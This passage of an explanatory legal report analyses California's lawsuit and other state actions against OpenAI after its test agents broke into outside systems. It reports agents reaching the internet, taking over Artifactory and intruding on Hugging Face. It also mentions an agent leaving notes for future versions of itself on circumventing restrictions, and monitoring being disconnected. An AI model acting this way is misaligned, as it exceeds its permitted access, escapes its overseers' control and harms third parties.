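Under California's Civil Code, a nuisance can be anything that harms health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. It is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a case about a street gang, the California Supreme Court added that the interference must be both substantial and unreasonable.

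OpenAI can argue that a break-in at one company is a private wrong that has ended. California Attorney General Bonta tries to avoid this argument by treating the continuing tests as the nuisance. He argues in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the press release announcing the suit, that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". This resembles LASST's argument that OpenAI makes other people bear the cost of its decisions.

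Nuisance law usually deals with more physical dangers, but California courts have applied it to companies' business decisions. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), an appeals court largely upheld a ruling against three companies for having promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier. The companies had to pay into a fund for removing the paint. The court required proof that they had actually known of the danger when they promoted the paint.

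If a judge applied that requirement to OpenAI, Bonta would have to show that the company knew its tests were hazardous. That would be much easier than showing that it knew agents were inside someone else's servers. OpenAI resumed the tests after seeing agents reach the internet in May and take over Artifactory in June.

OpenAI might prefer to rely on *In re Firearm Cases* (2005). California cities and counties had accused gun companies of selling in ways that helped criminals get weapons. An appeals court rejected the nuisance and UCL claims because the plaintiffs had not shown that the companies' practices caused criminals to get the guns. The comparison is not very close, though, because the gun companies had sold their products to others, while OpenAI was running the agents itself.

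### Deception, penalties and profits

To prove deception under the UCL, Bonta has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public. He does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone or that any customer relied on the statements.

OpenAI could respond that its safety statements were too general to be false, or that they were part of a public debate and so strongly protected as free speech. The California Supreme Court limited the second argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had defended the working conditions in its suppliers' factories through press releases and letters. The court held that a company describing its own operations to potential customers can be liable if the description is misleading. OpenAI's descriptions of how it tests its models seem similar to Nike's statements.

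The alleged deception could also be the most expensive part of the case. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted only the 80 incidents, the two OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. But courts can base the number of violations on how widely a company distributed misleading statements. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on more than 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. According to Bonta's complaint, ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. Most live outside California, and the state would have to show which statements reached whom, but the total could still be large.

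Boone reported that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he is challenging. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), the California Supreme Court barred private plaintiffs from recovering a defendant's profits unless the money had come from them. A law that took effect in 2024 lets the attorney general seek such profits. The amount would be hard to calculate because the model behind most of the attack was a prototype that OpenAI never planned to sell. Bonta could argue that unsafe testing helped OpenAI release other products sooner, or that misleading claims about safety attracted customers.

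Bonta's two claims do not include a separate one under SB 53, the state's new law on advanced AI, even though only the attorney general can seek its penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Bonta has not publicly explained why. The hack fell far short of the law's thresholds for a catastrophe, and OpenAI's internal policies may differ from the safety plan the law required it to publish.

### OpenAI's reply that California singled it out

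OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that California had singled out the company over a problem known to every major AI lab. He promised that OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office on safety standards for the whole industry.

The objection has some merit on fairness grounds, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed intrusions by their own models. But according to *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026), Bonta had told an audience in September that his office was "looking very closely" at Anthropic too. California has also documented far more about OpenAI's incidents than is publicly known about any other lab's, and the attack on Hugging Face was unusually large.

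The reply is a poor legal defense. Prosecutors can choose which cases to bring, and a defendant who challenges that choice normally has to show that they made it for an improper reason, such as race or religion. The reply may even help the state, because OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the hack if every major lab had recognized the problem.

Pusateri's promise of cooperation also conflicts with Bonta's statement that OpenAI handed over little after he subpoenaed it in September. A court could settle that dispute fairly easily by comparing the state's requests with what OpenAI sent.

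### How the state's suit compares with LASST's

As attorney general, Bonta does not face LASST's standing problem under the UCL. He can also sue over a public nuisance without showing the special harm that a private plaintiff must show.

Bonta can also largely avoid having to prove what makes LASST's anti-hacking claim under the CDAFA difficult, that OpenAI knew about unauthorized access to other people's computers. His allegation that OpenAI acted "knowingly" refers to developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and OpenAI has admitted much of that. He would have to prove the same knowledge as LASST if he relied on the CDAFA to show an unlawful business practice, but he could lose that argument and still win on deception or nuisance.

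AB 316, the California law against blaming an autonomous AI, also fits the state's case better than LASST's. The state claims harm to the public, including the people whose computers and data the agents reached, while LASST has to explain how the agents harmed LASST itself. Bonta told reporters that he rejects the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

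Bonta's case against the OpenAI Foundation is also clearer. He alleges that the Foundation can appoint and remove the for-profit company's board and is responsible for reviewing the company's safety and security practices. If so, he can argue that the Foundation failed at its own job. The reported parts of LASST's complaint don't explain the Foundation's role as well, but LASST could add the same allegations.

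The attorney general also had better tools for investigating. California law lets him subpoena documents before deciding whether to sue, while LASST had to file its case first, relying on public reports. Now that both have sued, they have similar rights to demand documents and question witnesses. The state has many more lawyers, and nine are listed on the first page of its complaint.

LASST and Bonta both want an injunction, but Bonta is asking for orders on how OpenAI tests and monitors its models. Unlike LASST's main proposed order, an order in the state's case could require the monitoring and containment that were missing in July, but Bonta will have to describe those precautions clearly enough for a judge to enforce them.

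The state would also have an advantage if it wanted a preliminary injunction. The California Supreme Court held in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983) that when a government sues to enforce a law that specifically provides for injunctions and shows that it will probably win, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. LASST would not get this presumption. Coverage of Bonta's suit does not mention a motion for early relief.

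### Does LASST's suit still matter?

The UCL allows public and private suits over the same conduct, so Bonta's case does not automatically end LASST's. But if he wins the order he wants, LASST's suit would add very little.

LASST's suit is more useful as a safeguard against a weak settlement. An attorney general has many priorities and may accept a fine and a promise to improve, without a trial or any admission. Whitmer has some reason to worry about this, because California and Delaware allowed a revised version of the OpenAI restructuring that his coalition had fought in 2025. LASST could refuse a settlement it thought too lenient and keep pressing for internal records.

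A settlement between OpenAI and Bonta might block LASST's suit. In *Citizens for Open Access v. Seadrift* (1998), state agencies had settled a dispute over public access to a beach in Marin County. When a citizens' group later sued over the same rights, an appeals court held that the settlement bound the group because the state had represented the public's interest. OpenAI could make the same argument against LASST. LASST would reply that it is suing over its own loss, but the order it wants would mainly protect the public, so OpenAI's argument could seriously threaten the suit.

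A trial in the state's case could help LASST instead. California courts can bar a defendant from disputing an issue it lost in an earlier case, even if the new plaintiff is different. If a judge in Bonta's case had to decide what OpenAI's staff knew in early July and found against the company, LASST might not have to prove that itself. A settlement would normally contain no such finding.

If LASST loses first, that could do the state some harm. The result would not bind Bonta, who is not a party to the suit, but an appeals court ruling that OpenAI did not cause its agents' break-in would be a precedent he would have to get around.

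### Could one judge hear both cases?

One judge could sensibly hear both cases, since they are in the same court, name the same companies and depend on many of the same witnesses. A joint trial would be fairly simple to organize because judges decide UCL claims without a jury and usually decide requests to end a nuisance the same way. California law allows a court to consolidate cases that share a question of law or fact. The court can also keep them separate but assign them to one judge, who could have OpenAI's witnesses testify once for both.

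OpenAI might prefer to pause LASST's case until the state's case ends. A pause would keep it from having to answer two sets of document demands. A judge might agree that the state's case should go first. LASST could offer to share documents and avoid repeating the state's questions.

A third case in the same court complicates the decision. In that case, Whitmer and Harrow represent four advocacy groups, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The groups sued several AI companies on November 12, four days before Bonta sued. Their other lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

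Those plaintiffs argue that the companies have no realistic plan for preventing harm from systems they do not fully understand. They quote several of the companies' leaders on the danger that AI could devastate or destroy humanity. Their suit does not single out OpenAI, and it is much broader than LASST's or Bonta's. A judge would have good reason to handle it separately, because evidence about OpenAI's test environment has little bearing on Google's or Meta's.

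### The letter from 15 states

The states' first organized response was an August 3 letter from 15 attorneys general to Sam Altman. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird led the group, which includes her counterparts in Texas, Florida, Pennsylvania and Alabama (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). All 15 are Republicans, unlike Bonta, who is a Democrat.

The Republican attorneys general argued that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, and asked it to stop the hacking evaluations until it could show that it could run them responsibly. They also told it not to punish staff who reported problems. The letter was not a court order, so OpenAI could legally ignore the request to stop. A spokesperson replied that the company took the questions seriously, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*.

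The attorneys general relied on press reports, because OpenAI and METR had not yet published their investigations. The warning signs they cited included notes that an agent had left, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get around OpenAI's restrictions. They also cited a report that someone or something had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests.

The demand to preserve evidence is probably the most useful part for LASST. The states listed 11 categories of material, including any complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards for testing, and warned that a court could punish OpenAI for losing them. OpenAI therefore cannot claim that, after August 3, it had no reason to expect a lawsuit. If messages about the July 7 restart disappeared after that date, a judge could hold it against the company.

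### Alabama's subpoena

Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall went further on August 24, when he announced a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). He is investigating whether OpenAI violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a section of which lets him demand documents without first filing a lawsuit. He said in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) that states must protect consumers while leaving room for innovation.

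Alabama Attorney General Marshall's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests, several of them for information missing from LASST's evidence. Marshall wants OpenAI to name everyone involved in the tests that led to the hack and everyone who had raised concerns about the safety of its testing. He also wants records of when OpenAI learned of the intrusion, descriptions of the safeguards it used, and documents showing what losses anyone suffered.

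Honest answers to those requests could show who approved the restart and whether anyone objected. But Alabama does not have to share what it receives, and states often keep such material confidential during an investigation. OpenAI may also object that the subpoena is too broad, since one request covers all documents relating to the intrusion. The subpoena is addressed to OpenAI OpCo, LLC, a company that LASST did not sue.

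No coverage up to December 5 mentions any published answers from OpenAI or a lawsuit by Alabama over the hack. Proving a violation could be difficult because a deceptive practices law deals with how a business treats consumers, and a break-in at another company does not clearly fit. Marshall would have a stronger case if he could show that OpenAI misled customers about its safeguards, as Bonta alleges.

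### Florida and the other ChatGPT cases

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, more than a month before the hack, so its original complaint could not have been about the hack. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state filed ten claims in Highlands County against five OpenAI companies and Altman personally. It seeks damages, an injunction, disgorgement of profits and up to $10,000 per violation.

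Four of the claims are for deceptive and unfair trade practices, and the others are for negligence, defective products, fraud and public nuisance. According to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*, Florida alleges that ChatGPT addicted children, helped mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. The state is also criminally investigating OpenAI. That investigation began after prosecutors read ChatGPT conversations with the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and it does not concern the hack either.

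On September 28, Florida asked for an early order to halt OpenAI's development work, a far more drastic remedy than any LASST seeks. An early order normally has to relate to the claims already in the case, so Florida would have trouble using the hack to justify one unless it connected the hack to its claims about ChatGPT or amended its complaint. Coverage of California's suit in November does not mention a ruling on Florida's request.

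At least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT by the time Bonta filed, according to Boone. In June, 42 state attorneys general also began a joint investigation of OpenAI's safety and data privacy, according to Azernews' *OpenAI investigated by 42 US State attorneys general*. New York and Colorado are leading it, and their June 12 subpoenas sought information on user data, the protection of minors and the marketing of ChatGPT, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Regulation News Today*.

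These cases could still affect LASST's. They give OpenAI a reason to seek a broad settlement with the states, which might cover the company's testing. They could also produce rulings on whether an AI company creates a public nuisance, but a decision from another state would not bind a California judge.

### Federal authorities

The Federal Trade Commission could act over the hack under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. Its earlier inquiries into OpenAI concerned other problems. In 2023 it demanded records about the security of users' data and about false statements ChatGPT had made about people. In September 2025 it ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. Those orders were for a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

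Coverage of the California and LASST suits mentions no FTC case over the hack. Such a case would probably resemble the unfairness part of LASST's suit, and the FTC would not have to prove that OpenAI knew about the break-in. Private groups cannot sue under Section 5 of the FTC Act.

It mentions no federal criminal charge either. Hugging Face's report to the FBI, which the 15 attorneys general cited in their letter, does not mean prosecutors are considering one.

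### Australia and the other victims

Australia's response has so far been political, and coverage of the break-ins there does not mention a prosecution or a civil suit.

A prosecution under Australia's Criminal Code would face much the same obstacle as LASST's main claim, because the basic offense of unauthorized access to restricted data requires proof that the defendant intended the access and knew it was unauthorized. Australian law makes a company's state of mind easier to prove, since prosecutors can rely on a corporate culture that tolerated or encouraged the offense. Bonta's claims about OpenAI's culture would be relevant, but prosecutors would need much stronger evidence than a general preference for speed. The AI safety law that Australia plans to introduce in 2027 is unlikely to apply to break-ins in June 2026.

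Press coverage up to December 5 mentions no lawsuit by RubyGems, by Hugging Face's users or by the organizations that OpenAI has warned, and no ruling or settlement in any case over the hacks. More suits could follow as those organizations work out what the agents took. Employees whose personal records the agents reached could claim a more direct injury than LASST can, but they would still need to show a financial loss to sue under the UCL.
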